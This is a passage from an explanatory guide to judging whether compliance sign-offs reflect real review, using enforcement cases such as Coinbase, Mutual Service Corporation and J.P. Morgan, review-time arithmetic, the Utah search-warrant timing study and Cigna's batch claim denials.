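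The growth of a backlog is a rough measure of the staff shortage. Block's backlog grew by about 150,000 alerts over roughly two years, or 500 business days, so about 300 more alerts arrived each business day than its analysts cleared. If each alert took twenty minutes to review, Block was short of about a dozen full-time analysts, or about three if each took five minutes. Hiring either number would not have been an enormous expense for a company of Block's size.

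Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to review it and recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report. NYDFS found that between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before a case investigation began, and 129 days before a report was filed. Some reports took more than a year. The customers could keep using the platform during these delays.

Analysts can have a large backlog and still rush the alerts they close. Shinhan Bank America had a "chronically understaff[ed]" anti-money-laundering department and a sizeable backlog, according to *Fintech Focus*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block. The bank filed several hundred suspicious activity reports an average of about 119 days late. Money Laundering News adds that its analysts lacked the training and experience to make well-supported decisions. They sometimes cleared an alert because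 the bank had filed a report before, without analysing the customer's current activity. The bank admitted to FinCEN that it had wilfully broken the law between April 2016 and March 2021.

Barclays Capital's backlog consisted of account statements. To detect conflicts of interest and insider trading, the firm required employees to declare the brokerage accounts they held elsewhere and get clearance before trading in them, and it then checked the statements. When the firm closed its offices during the pandemic, delays and organisational changes left many statements missing or unread.

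According to FINRA (2026), Barclays failed to collect or review about 8,200 statements from about 700 accounts on time from July 2021 through June 2022. Employees made 161 trades in these accounts without clearance during that year, and the firm didn't spot them in time because of the backlog. FINRA did not find that anyone had traded on inside information. Barclays settled for $325,000 in December 2025 and has since worked through the backlog.

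A company-wide percentage would have hidden most of this. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Supervisory Failures Over Outside Brokerage Accounts*, Barclays received electronic data for about 93 per cent of outside accounts and relied on paper statements for the other 7 per cent. The 700 accounts were about half of the paper group, or 3 to 4 per cent of the total. A manager could have correctly reported that more than 95 per cent of outside accounts were under proper review. But 8,200 statements from 700 accounts is nearly twelve per account. If the statements were monthly, Barclays reviewed almost nothing from those accounts on time for a year.

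Some of the statements had never arrived, so a count of the unread paper would have understated how many went unreviewed. To find the missing ones, an assessor would have to work out from the list of declared accounts how many statements the firm should have received.

### A backlog cleared in haste

A firm under pressure to reduce its backlog of alerts can produce many sign-offs quickly. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase did this before its January 2023 settlement with New York, in which it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend $50 million on compliance. The regulator found that Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by late 2021 (UPI, 2023).

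Coinbase hired more than 1,000 contractors to deal with the alerts, according to *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*, an account of the order by the law firm White & Case. Three contractors resolved about 73,000 of the alerts, and more than half of those failed a later quality check.

Total staffing would have looked ample here, since 1,000 contractors sharing 100,000 alerts would have had about 100 each. Only a count for each reviewer would have shown that three people were closing more than 24,000 alerts each. If they took a year, each closed about 97 a day and had just under five minutes per alert, much like the analysts in Texas. If they took six months, they had about two and a half minutes per alert. The capacity calculation should therefore cover each person and each week as well as the whole department.

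Coinbase had not monitored whether contractors attended their training and had no system for auditing their work, according to McDermott's *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement with Coinbase for Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Deficiencies*. Its quality staff noticed problems in March 2022. Coinbase then hired an audit firm to re-examine the alerts that the busiest contractors had cleared, and the firm reported the failures that July.

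The re-examination of Coinbase's closed alerts found that the reviews were poor, which is much stronger evidence than the speed of the work. A sudden fall in the backlog may have a good explanation, such as extra staff, better software or a batch of duplicates. The re-examination doesn't mean that the contractors let through 36,000 suspicious transactions, though, because an alert can fail a quality check for inadequate notes even when closing it was correct.

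The three patterns support different conclusions. When alerts remain open past their deadline, the firm has failed to review them, and the assessor can report that without judging any reviewer. If the staffing figures are right, mass closure like that at Velocity means that most of the sign-offs can't reflect an investigation. A backlog that disappears within a few weeks is, by itself, only a reason to sample the closed alerts. A firm can go through all three patterns in turn, and its sign-offs may be least reliable at the end, even though its backlog report will look best then.

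### Alerts that the software never raised

The number of alerts a firm reviewed can match the number raised even when the firm has missed most of what it should have reviewed. Velocity's disabled check for prearranged trading raised no alerts for three years, so there were none to compare with the reviews.

Missing data has the same effect. According to FINRA, Credit Suisse's US brokerage failed to send hundreds of millions of trade and order records to its surveillance systems, and the firm had noted in four of its own audits that the database feeding those systems was leaving data out. Analysts there could not have seen the missing trades, however long they spent on each alert.

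Thresholds can also be too high. Block's software raised no alert on a Bitcoin transfer until more than 1 per cent of the receiving wallet's exposure was to wallets connected with terrorism, and the company had no risk analysis to justify that figure. At CommunityBank of Texas, the officer in charge exempted certain "well-known" customers to reduce the analysts' workload, and some of those customers were later convicted of financial crimes. Wachovia and U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts to suit the staff they had.

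The assessor therefore needs a list of the checks that were active each month, with the number of alerts from each. A check that falls from 500 alerts to none needs an explanation, as does a new system that finds less than the old one. When Shinhan changed its monitoring software, the new system missed 468 alerts that had led to suspicious activity reports under the old one. A firm can make this comparison whenever it runs both systems on the same data.

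### When most alerts are false

Compliance staff can reasonably object to this arithmetic. Most alerts are false, staff recognize the common false ones on sight, and spending twenty minutes on each would waste time. For example, the principal who closed the index fund alert in three seconds did nothing wrong.

Velocity's own figures lend the objection some support. Its old system raised about 3,500 alerts a month, and the new one raised at least 570,000. Manipulation by Velocity's customers can't plausibly have increased 160-fold in the summer of 2023, so the great majority of the new alerts were probably false alarms. The exchange described the trading only as potentially manipulative and made no finding on how many of the alerts were justified.

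A reviewer can also be quick with most alerts and careful with the rest. If the single reviewer with 163 alerts a day spends half a minute on each obviously innocent one, she has time for about 20 full investigations of twenty minutes each. This would be a sensible way to work, and her average would still be under three minutes per alert.

But over 900 days she would complete about 18,000 full investigations, which would leave notes, searches, questions to customers and escalations. Velocity closed more than 147,000 of fewer than 150,000 alerts without any investigation, so no more than about 3,000 can have received one. The firm was therefore not using the time saved by quick closures to work carefully on the difficult alerts. This comparison is better evidence against the firm than the three-minute average.

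A firm that closes most alerts quickly should be able to produce a written rule for doing so. The rule should state which facts make an alert harmless, and a principal should have approved it before analysts started using it. The alerts closed quickly should fit the rule. For example, if the rule lets analysts close alerts on orders below a certain size without investigating, an assessor can search the quickly closed alerts for larger orders.

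A written rule for choosing which alerts to review isn't enough if nobody tests what it leaves out. SpeedRoute, another brokerage, decided to review an alert only if the client had set off at least three in one security in a day, or six in a week. According to FX News Group's *FINRA fines SpeedRoute for alleged rule violations*, FINRA found this unreasonably narrow because a client who set off fewer alerts, or spread them over several securities, escaped review. SpeedRoute's reviewers also didn't try to identify patterns.

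That last failure matters even when nearly every alert is innocent on its own. One pair of matching orders may be a coincidence, but forty pairs between the same two customers probably aren't. An analyst who dismisses each pair in ten seconds could make a defensible decision every time and still miss the scheme. Closing alerts quickly is therefore easier to defend if someone also reviews them grouped by customer, and the file should contain evidence of that review.

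The most persuasive record would be a second review, in which an independent person re-examines a random sample of closed alerts. If the reviewer thoroughly checks 300 alerts and finds every closure correct, the firm can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of its closures were wrong. At twenty minutes each, these checks take 100 hours, less than three weeks of one person's time. An error rate just under 1 per cent could still mean more than 1,400 mistakes among 147,000 closures, so a firm handling serious risks may want a larger sample, or a separate one for its riskiest customers. Velocity checked none of its closed alerts, so it had no such result to weigh against the count.

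## Reading the entries: initials, stock phrases and false dates

By the end of October 2004, Mutual Service Corporation, a Florida brokerage, had recorded reviews with false dates for all 597 of its overdue annuity trades. Each record named a qualified principal and gave a date a day or two after the trade, but nobody had reviewed any of the trades on those dates, and the principal had never looked at most of them. Comparing totals would not have revealed the problem, because every trade in the backlog had a recorded review.

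FINRA's *Department of Enforcement vs. Kevin L. Cohen* (2010) is an appeal decision in the case. Its findings followed a contested hearing, so they are firmer than those in a settlement.

### The annuity trades at Mutual Service Corporation

A variable annuity is a contract in which an insurance company promises an investor periodic payments, starting immediately or later. Leaving one early can cost the investor a surrender charge, so a broker who moves an elderly customer from one annuity to another may do serious financial harm. In 2001 FINRA found, among other failings, that Mutual Service lacked evidence that principals had reviewed these sales. The firm responded by setting up a small trade review team.

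Every day the team received a list of annuity trades with warning signs, such as a customer over 70, a trade exceeding 15 per cent of the customer's net worth, or missing age or financial details. Kevin Cohen, a registered principal, reviewed the list, which held 30 to 45 trades on an average day. The review took him three hours or more, or at least four to six minutes per trade. If he had questions, he or a colleague asked the broker for more information. He then filled in an online form, recording whether he approved the trade, why, and on what date, and picking his own name from a menu. Denise Roth, a principal in the operations department, gave the final approval. Speed mattered because the firm could reverse an unsuitable sale without cost only for a short period afterwards.

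By January 2004 the compliance department had shrunk from about 17 people to 12, and more were leaving. It also had to write to about 85,000 mutual fund customers who might be owed discounts. Cohen's team fell at least two weeks behind on the list in February, and in mid-March managers told the team to stop reviewing it so that Cohen could work on the discounts. He resumed reviewing the list on June 1, but only for new trades.

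In August, Dennis Kaminski, the executive in charge, lent the team three people from other departments. One of them, Graham Taylor, came from marketing and had no compliance experience. Cohen trained him, gave him the 597 trades and told him to choose Cohen's name from the menu, which did not include Taylor's. Neither Cohen nor Gari Sanfilippo, who ran the team, asked the computer staff to add Taylor's name.

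Taylor thought he was doing data entry while Cohen and Sanfilippo did the actual reviews. Cohen thought Taylor was qualified to review the trades, and checked only five or six of them a week. Taylor and Cohen could therefore each believe the other had examined a trade when neither had examined it properly.

At first Taylor entered the true dates, but Roth noticed that these showed how late the reviews were. FINRA found that Roth then ordered the team to backdate the reviews, at the direction of her own supervisor, who denied it. Taylor backdated the rest of his reviews and changed the dates he had already entered. Roth backdated her own approvals to match.

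Cohen also falsified a set of letters. The firm had told FINRA in May 2004 that it was already using a new report on annuity exchanges, but it did not start until October. The report listed brokers who had made five or more exchanges in a month, each of whom was supposed to get a letter asking for an explanation. Cohen wrote 49 letters backdated to as early as January, signed them, put copies in the files and destroyed the originals. He said he had understood Sanfilippo to want records that looked as if the monthly reviews had taken place all year. FINRA did not find enough evidence that Sanfilippo had ordered or known about the fake letters.

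No witness disclosed the false entries early in FINRA's investigation. Cohen testified for two days in December 2004 and described his review of the daily list in detail, but did not mention that the review had stopped. Sanfilippo and Kaminski did not mention it in their first interviews either. Cohen was the first witness to disclose the backdating, in his third round of testimony in April 2005.

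The hearing panel barred Cohen and Sanfilippo from the industry, partly because of what it called the firm's "culture of gamesmanship". The appeal body reduced both bars to 18-month suspensions. It still considered the falsification intentional and egregious, but the two men were low in the hierarchy, had followed orders and had not created the culture. It also gave Cohen credit for his disclosure. It increased Kaminski's penalty from a six-month suspension as a principal to 18 months in any capacity, with a $50,000 fine. He had received months of warnings about staffing, done little about them and concealed the problems from FINRA. Roth, who did not appeal, remained barred, and Taylor received a letter of caution.

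FINRA did not show that any customer had lost money, but it refused to treat this as an excuse. The penalties give an assessor reason to look beyond the name in the "approved by" field. The person who typed the entries received the lightest penalty, and the manager who had left the department understaffed was suspended for as long as the man whose name was on the entries.

### Comments that would fit any alert

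Anyone who can establish the true date can show that the recorded one is false. Stock comments are harder to judge because they may be true.

From January 2016 to April 2020, a broker at J.P. Morgan Securities put customers into concentrated holdings of high-yield securities, bought partly with borrowed money. The customers included older people and people with a moderate tolerance for risk. Nicholson's *FINRA Fines J.P. Morgan Securities $3.25M Over Supervisory Failures* reports that the firm's monitoring system raised nearly 10,000 alerts on these accounts, more than 2,500 of them for over-concentration (too much money in too few investments). Supervisory staff closed many of the alerts with boilerplate responses, without reviewing the individual customers. GRC Report's *JPMorgan Securities Hit With $3.25 Million FINRA Fine Over Supervision Lapses* gives a similar account. The firm settled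 in April 2026 without admitting or denying the findings, and declined to comment for ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Slams J.P. Morgan Securities With $3.25M Fine Over Rep's Risky Strategy* (2026).

Ten thousand alerts over 52 months is about nine every business day, all on the customers of one broker. Whether a holding is too concentrated depends on the customer's age, wealth and risk tolerance. A reviewer who had checked those facts would have written something different about a retired couple than about a wealthy investor who had asked for risky bonds, so the same sentence on both accounts suggests that the reviewer checked neither customer's circumstances.

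The records could have misled even a reviewer who did look. Nicholson also reports that the firm changed the recorded risk tolerance of dozens of these customers from "moderate" to "aggressive" without checking with them. After such a change, the holdings would have matched the customer's profile, and a comment saying so would have been accurate. An assessor therefore needs the history of the customer's data as well as the entry. If someone changed the risk tolerance shortly before a run of alerts closed, she should find out who asked for the change and whether the customer knew.

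The customers could have contradicted the record, but the firm gave them little opportunity. After the broker objected, the firm did not send them letters about activity in their accounts. It also let him withhold written margin call notices, which warn borrowers that they must put in more money. He claimed to phone customers before each trade, but the firm never verified this. When markets fell in March 2020, the customers lost heavily and began to file claims. The firm has since paid them more than $55 million. According to ThinkAdvisor, FINRA's case began with a review of one customer's claim.

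TradingBlock, a Chicago brokerage, required reviewers to write a comment explaining how they resolved each surveillance alert. In a settlement published in August 2026, FINRA found that the reviewers routinely closed alerts with a "generic, pre-populated comment", so they may not have typed anything. Text that was already there when the reviewer opened the alert is evidence only of how someone configured the software.

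TradingBlock also missed a customer who was spoofing thinly traded options. He did this on at least 21 days in two months and made over $1 million, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker Settles FINRA Charges for Trade Surveillance Failures*. The firm missed him because of its software, not because of the empty comments. The software looked only for orders cancelled within seconds, but a deceptive order in such options can stay open for minutes, so there was no alert to comment on.

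### "Compliant" and "no problems"

A broker at Great Point Capital sent retail customers more than a thousand emails with misleading or exaggerated claims about private placements, which are investments sold without a public offering. Dozens also falsely called him an investment banker. FINRA says in its notice of the April 2026 settlement that supervisory staff marked all of the emails "compliant". FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*, which draws on the settlement letter, says instead that the firm's system flagged 130 of the emails and staff marked all 130 compliant.

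The narrower figure is probably the better one to use because it separates the emails the software picked out from the rest. It also means there were two failures: the software let through nearly nine in ten of the misleading emails, and the staff passed every one it caught.

If a reviewer had a one-in-ten chance of stopping each of the 130 emails, and each decision was independent, she would pass all of them about once in a million attempts. But the decisions were probably not independent, because the emails came from one man selling similar products, and a reviewer who misunderstood the rules could have read every word and approved them all. The word "compliant" doesn't show whether the reviewer lacked competence or attention. The false job title is more informative, because a reviewer could have checked it against the broker's registration.

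An older SEC case, *In the Matter of Sandra Logay*, concerns the signed checklists of a Prudential Securities branch manager in Missouri. An administrative law judge issued the initial decision in 2000 after a hearing with 16 witnesses. Logay had to complete a supervision checklist each month and review every broker's customer statements at least once a quarter. For reviews in June 1991, December 1991 and March 1992, she recorded that she had found no problems in the accounts of a broker named Daniel Zessinger.

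One of those accounts held the life savings of Mildred Weir, a 90-year-old widow with Alzheimer's disease. Zessinger made 109 trades in it over eighteen months, worth more than $1 million, and lost about $67,000 of the original $117,913. The account would have needed an annual return of 53 per cent to cover its costs. Weir's son had signed a blank form, on which Zessinger wrote "growth" and "speculation" as Weir's investment objectives. As at J.P. Morgan, the trading matched a customer profile that the customer had not approved. When another customer's son complained, Logay told him that the form listed speculation as his parents' objective. The son replied that his parents were in their seventies and would never have chosen it.

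The firm also required her to personally contact customers whose accounts were unusually active and have a substantive conversation with them. The Weirs got a letter thanking them for their business. Logay did phone two other customers, and noted that one had called Zessinger "a great watchdog" and that the others, a retired couple, were "very satisfied [and] making money".

Those notes do not look like stock phrases, and the judge accepted that the calls took place. But Logay had not discussed investment objectives or the speculative securities in the accounts. She had asked little more than whether the customers had any problems, while Zessinger was falsely telling customers that they were making money. One customer later admitted that he had tried to hide some of his investments from Logay. A specific comment is good evidence that a conversation happened, but an assessor still has to check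 whether the reviewer asked the important questions.

Logay said she had believed Zessinger when he told her the complaints about him were baseless. In her favour, the firm had never trained her in what a substantive conversation was, and after it put Zessinger under closer supervision, his trade corrections fell from 25 or more a month to single figures. But by the end of 1991 he had more complaints against him than any other broker in the office, and none of the others had even two or three. In March 1992 Logay sent him a note praising his "problemless business". The judge ruled that her supervision had not been reasonable in the circumstances.

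Weekly sign-offs failed in a similar way at a brokerage in Newark, New Jersey. Quest CE, a compliance training company, summarises FINRA's settlement with a principal there who signed off the weekly trade reviews but did not focus on frequent trading, large trades with borrowed money or high commissions. Two brokers charged customers more than $300,000 in under six months, while the firm's records listed a third broker as responsible for those accounts. The principal knew that the third broker was 20 years old and had almost no experience, and that the other two could not get registered in the customers' home states. FINRA found that he would have learned who was really advising the customers if he had called them. He accepted a four-month suspension as a principal and a $5,000 fine.

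Logay and the Newark principal had each looked at something and signed for it. Neither faced a charge of inventing a review, and the dispute was about what the signature covered. Some firms never define this in advance. FINRA found that supervisors at Windsor Street Capital reviewed daily lists of trades with no particular requirements for how to conduct, document or follow up the review.

### Searching a file for empty entries

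An assessor can check for most of these problems with a spreadsheet. This is useful where the totals look reasonable, but it adds little at a firm like Velocity Clearing, where the count has already ruled out real reviews for most alerts.

She can begin by removing names, dates and amounts from the comments, then grouping those that match and counting each group. Suppose the brokerage in the earlier example closed 1,700 alerts in March, and 1,190 of them carry the words "activity consistent with customer's history". That may be acceptable if a principal approved the phrase for a defined kind of harmless alert, so she looks for entries where the phrase can't be true. If 35 of the accounts had opened the same week as their alerts, those customers had no history, and the 35 comments are wrong even if the others are right. A few such entries are better evidence than the repetition.

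This search stops working once an AI agent drafts the comments. An agent can write 1,190 different paragraphs, each with the right customer's name and trades, and the analyst can accept them all without reading them. The firm should therefore keep the agent's draft next to the version the analyst saved. An unchanged draft proves little, since a good one needs no changes. But if the analyst corrected a wrong account number or struck out a conclusion, she must have read at least that part.

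The next thing to check is whether reviewers asked questions and what they did with the answers. Taylor never contacted a broker about any of the 597 trades, and understood that he had no authority to. Missing customer information was one reason a trade could be on the list, so a careful reviewer would probably have needed to ask about at least some of them. SpeedRoute's reviewers did send questions to clients, but they often accepted vague or repetitive replies without trying to confirm them, according to FX News Group.

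Sorting the file by person can expose a pattern that the original order hides. In date order, the J.P. Morgan alerts would have been scattered among those of every other broker at the firm, but sorting by broker would have put thousands of them together. The assessor then looks for any entry that refers to an earlier one. If the fortieth alert on a customer has the same comment as the first, and nobody mentions the other 39, the reviewers were probably treating each alert in isolation.

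Dates need a different approach, because a well-run team also meets its deadlines. Mutual Service generally allowed three days for a review, so a date one or two days after the trade was normal. But the prompt reviews recorded from the middle of March should have looked odd, because the team had been at least two weeks behind in February, it was losing staff, and the man named as reviewer had been moved to other work. An assessor can plot the delay between trade and review for each week and compare it with staffing. Late entries in a difficult month make the other dates more believable, even though they are embarrassing for the firm.

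The totals at Mutual Service were odd too. At Cohen's average of 30 trades a day, the list for the roughly 54 business days of the halt should have held more than 1,600 trades, nearly three times the 597 that Taylor reviewed. FINRA's decision doesn't explain the difference. Other borrowed staff may have handled some of the trades, or Cohen's average may describe a busier period. Someone with access to the lists could have found out quickly.

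None of these signs proves that a particular entry is empty. They tell the assessor which entries to check against other evidence.

### Traces that the signer does not control

The reviewer writes the entry, so its text alone can never fully confirm that it is true. The best check is a record that another person or system made at the time for a different purpose, and that the reviewer could not easily change.

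In 2004 Mutual Service's software let the reviewer type in the date of the review. The firm later changed the software to enter the date automatically, which would have stopped Taylor from backdating, at least without help from someone who could alter the database. Many databases also number their records in the order users create them. If a review dated March 17 has a higher number than one from August, somebody created it after the August one.

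The fake letters were even easier to check, because each was supposed to have reached a broker. Cohen asked a colleague to contact those brokers for the information the letters requested, and many said they had never received a letter. An examiner could have learned the same thing by phoning a few of the 49.

| What the entry claims | Trace to compare it with | What the trace leaves open |
|---|---|---|
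| Reviewed on March 17 | Time and record number that the database assigned | Whether the reviewer read anything |
| Approved by a named principal | User account and computer that saved the entry | Who was at the keyboard |
| Checked the account documents | Access log of the document system | Whether a colleague had sent her copies |
| Phoned the customer | Phone records and the customer's own account | What they discussed, if memories differ |
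| Sent a letter | Mail log and the recipient's answer | Whether anyone followed it up |
| Inspected a branch office | Door records and travel expenses | How thorough the inspection was |

Login records are weaker evidence than they look, because one person can log in with another's credentials. At MCAP, another brokerage, a principal used a colleague's user ID and password to submit more than 75 regulatory forms to FINRA, which made it appear that the colleague was responsible for them, according to FINRA. The access log would have shown the colleague's ID every time. The colleague's door records, or the address of the computer used, might have exposed this if the two worked in different places. For people who work from home, the firm's remote-access log can often replace door records.

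Suppose an analyst recorded that she checked the account-opening documents for 50 alerts, but the document system's log shows that she opened them for only five. Before accusing her, the assessor should find out how often the log fails to record that someone opened a document. The assessor can take 50 alerts for which another analyst quoted details found only in those documents, and look them up in the same log. If the log shows that the analyst opened the documents for 46 of the 50, it misses about one in twelve, which can't explain 45 missing records out of 50. If it shows only 20, it is too unreliable to use against anyone.

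A log gives stronger evidence that a check was not done than that it was. If a reliable log shows that nobody opened a file, an entry recording a check of that file is almost certainly false, unless the reviewer had a copy from somewhere else. If the log shows that the reviewer opened the file, that proves only that it was on their screen.

An assessor should ask for these traces before she reads the comments, and get them from the people who run the systems, not from the department whose reviews she is checking. Firms often delete access and door logs after a few months but keep sign-offs for years, so by the time someone doubts an old approval, the entry may be the only record left.

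## Timing the review

Software that logs when an item appeared on a reviewer's screen usually also logs when she made her decision, and the interval between the two is the review time. An assessor can often calculate it for every sign-off in a file before reading any comments. A very short review time can show that the reviewer did not read the item. For example, an analyst who closed an alert four seconds after a full page of text appeared did not read the page. But a long review time does not show that the reviewer read the item, because an analyst who took ten minutes may have studied the page or may have been doing something else.

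The capacity calculation gives the most time reviewers could have spent on an average alert. Review times show how they divided their time among alerts.

### Starting and stopping the clock

A useful log records at least three times for each item: when the software displayed it, when the reviewer first interacted with it, such as by scrolling or opening a linked document, and when she recorded her decision. Many systems record only when the item joined the queue and when the decision was made. The interval between those includes the time before anyone looked at the item, so it is nearly useless for timing the review. Hospitals can similarly measure the time from when a drug-safety warning appears until the prescriber dismisses it, which researchers call dwell time.

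An analyst's first recorded action is sometimes enough to show that she didn't read the whole alert. If the alert fills three screens and that action is the click that closed it, she never saw the last two, however long the window was open.

Some systems also subtract idle time, such as any stretch of more than a minute without a keystroke or mouse movement. This better reflects normal working pace, but it can undercount review time, because someone reading a dense page may not touch the keyboard or mouse for two minutes. An assessor who wants to show that a review was too short should use the whole interval from display to decision, and add the intervals together if the reviewer opened the item more than once.

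FINRA's rules already describe a clock of this kind, but for compliance meetings rather than reviews. Brokerage staff must attend one every year, and under Rule 3110.04 a firm that holds it as an on-demand webcast must ensure that each person attends the whole meeting. FINRA's example is a platform with a unique login that tracks time spent, has viewers click throughout to confirm they are still there, and collects an attestation at the end.

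The combination in the webcast example is sensible, because a viewer could leave the video running in an empty room or click through it in two minutes, but doing both would be harder. It still shows only attendance, since viewers can do a lot of other work between clicks, as people do in online compliance courses.

### Working out a minimum time

To decide whether a review time is too short, an assessor needs something to compare it with. A simple minimum is

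minimum time = words to read ÷ reading speed + time to open linked evidence

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of how judges review search warrants, cites a meta-analysis that puts adults' silent reading of English nonfiction at 238 words a minute. It also tries speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute, to allow for judges who read faster. The top of that range is closer to scanning a text for particular words than to reading it. An assessor who may accuse somebody should use the fast figure, while a manager planning how many reviewers to hire should use the slow one.

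The AI agent presents the Tuesday alert with a 180-word summary, a table of orders with 60 entries, and a link to a 300-word account-opening form. That is a total of 540 words if each table entry counts as one word. The analyst needs perhaps ten seconds to open the form and the list of related accounts.

Suppose an agent rewrites the part of the surveillance software that decides which orders are close enough to the end of trading to raise an alert. The change affects 400 lines, but 250 are in a file generated by another program, which nobody needs to read. The other 150 lines average eight words or symbols each, and the agent's explanation adds 200 words, making 1,400 words and symbols in total. The reviewer should also open the test results and two files that depend on the changed code, which takes about ten seconds each.

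| | Alert | Code change |
|---|---|---|
| Words to read | 540 | 1,400 |
| Reading at 650 words a minute | 50 seconds | 2 min 9 s |
| Reading at 238 words a minute | 2 min 16 s | 5 min 53 s |
| Opening linked evidence | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Minimum time | 1 minute | 2 min 39 s |
| Time at an ordinary pace | 2 min 26 s | 6 min 23 s |

If the log shows that the reviewer approved the code after 40 seconds, she did not read the change. Four minutes would have been long enough to read it, but she may still have missed that the new version ignores orders on days when the market closes early. The minimum reading time doesn't include time to think. It is also based on how fast people read prose, and code takes longer because the reader has to work out what each line does.

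The difficult part is deciding which words the reviewer had to read. The principal who rightly closed the index fund alert in three seconds would have failed a minimum based on the whole screen. It therefore helps to calculate two minimums, one for everything on the screen and one for only the facts needed for the decision. A reviewer whose time falls between the two skipped something, which may be reasonable, but one whose time falls below the lower minimum did not review the item in that session.

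Someone who knows the work should list the essential facts before the assessor looks at the times, so that nobody is tempted to choose a list that produces the desired answer. The firm can also time a few careful reviewers on the same kind of item. At Mutual Service Corporation, the three hours Cohen spent on a day's list would have been a fair starting point.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

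The study of search warrants is about the closest public research comes to a large set of timed sign-offs. A US police officer who wants to search a home or a phone usually has to swear an affidavit setting out the grounds, and a judge has to decide independently whether they amount to probable cause. In Utah this happens online. The judge on call gets a notification, logs in and clicks on the affidavit. The review time runs from that click until the judge either denies the application and gives a reason, or approves it and sends back the warrant.

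De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained these times, to the second, for 33,465 applications that 119 judges handled between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds, and one in ten took less than a minute. Judges approved 93 per cent of applications on first submission and 98 per cent eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew.

The researchers also had the affidavits for the approved warrants. The median affidavit had 979 words, which take a minute and a half to read at 650 words a minute and just over four minutes at 238. The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the affidavits they approved.

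That is probably right, but skimming is not always a failure. Besides the facts, an affidavit contains standard wording and a passage on the officer's qualifications. When the researchers used a language model to pick out only the facts, the median length fell to 465 words. A judge who went straight to the facts could have read them at an ordinary pace in under two minutes, with almost a minute left to decide. The median time of three minutes therefore doesn't show that the typical warrant got no real review.

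The fastest approvals are much harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 warrants within a minute, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The affidavits for these warrants were no shorter than the rest, with a median of 1,008 words. The researchers read a random sample of 40. One contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument for entering a home at night without knocking, and the judge approved the warrant in 46 seconds. Reading the affidavit would have taken more than four minutes even at 650 words a minute.

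Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that let police seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector, without naming its owner or a place to search. The researchers think the mistake was harmless in practice, but as written, the warrant covered anybody's rose gold iPhone. The affidavit gave only four sentences of facts, so 39 seconds may have been enough to read them. The evidence against this approval is the mistake, which a judge who read the finished warrant should have caught.

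The study has limits that an assessor inside a firm could avoid. Utah did not keep the text of denied applications, so the researchers couldn't check whether those were longer or more complicated. Some judges also said the system occasionally logged them out during a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, some of the recorded times are too short. The researchers found no sign of this, but admit that their version of the data would probably not have shown it.

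Utah's judiciary rejects the study's conclusions. It says that it pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that by its own figures judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant (KSL NewsRadio, *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026).

The 12-minute figure is a mean and the three-minute figure is a median, so both can be right. Half the reviews can take three minutes or less while a few very long ones raise the mean. In the researchers' own data, the mean fell from 22 minutes 45 seconds to 9 minutes 3 seconds once they removed 17 of the 33,465 reviews, which supposedly lasted more than 60 hours each. Earlier figures from the same system are similarly skewed. Utah Public Radio reported an average of about eight minutes for nearly 9,400 warrants approved in the year from April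 2017, but judges approved almost 60 per cent of them in under three minutes and about 3 per cent in under 30 seconds.

If the judiciary is right about errors in the data, which is still disputed, some of the very short times may be wrong. But even a correct average doesn't disprove a finding about the fastest tenth.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known review time in this field comes from the US health insurer Cigna. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In many states, an insurer's doctor has to review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds.

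The system, which Cigna calls PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), compares each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. Former employees said that mismatches went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. That is a fifth of a second each, so the 1.2 seconds is probably a batch time divided by the number of claims, not the time a doctor spent looking at any one claim.

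The counts lead to the same conclusion without any timing data. A company scorecard credited one medical director with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for eight hours on each of about 40 working days, she would have had under ten seconds per claim. That isn't enough to open a patient's records and read them. (Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the scorecard figures were denials. Cigna didn't respond to detailed questions about them.)

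Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that describing it as letting doctors reject claims without examining them was "incorrect". It added that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that in court the company called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding of PxDx.

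A more serious defence than any of these is that if competent doctors drew up the list with care, a computer can apply it, and a second look at each mismatch may add little. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said much the same when he called manual review of every rejection an "administrative hassle". But in that case the decision worth examining is the approval of the list, because the signatures on individual denials don't reflect any further judgement. ProPublica's article opens with a patient, himself a physician, who received a letter signed by a medical director refusing $350 for a vitamin D test as not medically necessary. A reader would naturally take that letter as a doctor's judgement of his case.

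His appeal shows why we shouldn't expect too much from longer reviews. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial, saying the patient had no previously documented vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer later overruled both doctors, and Cigna paid.

Patients sued in California in 2023, and their complaint repeats the 1.2-second figure. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. It also found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. Cigna sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial, and its medical officer testified that there were no such letters for those three. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this. Before applying a batch time to a particular decision, an assessor should check that the decision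 went through the batch process, since other claims at the same company may have had a slower review.

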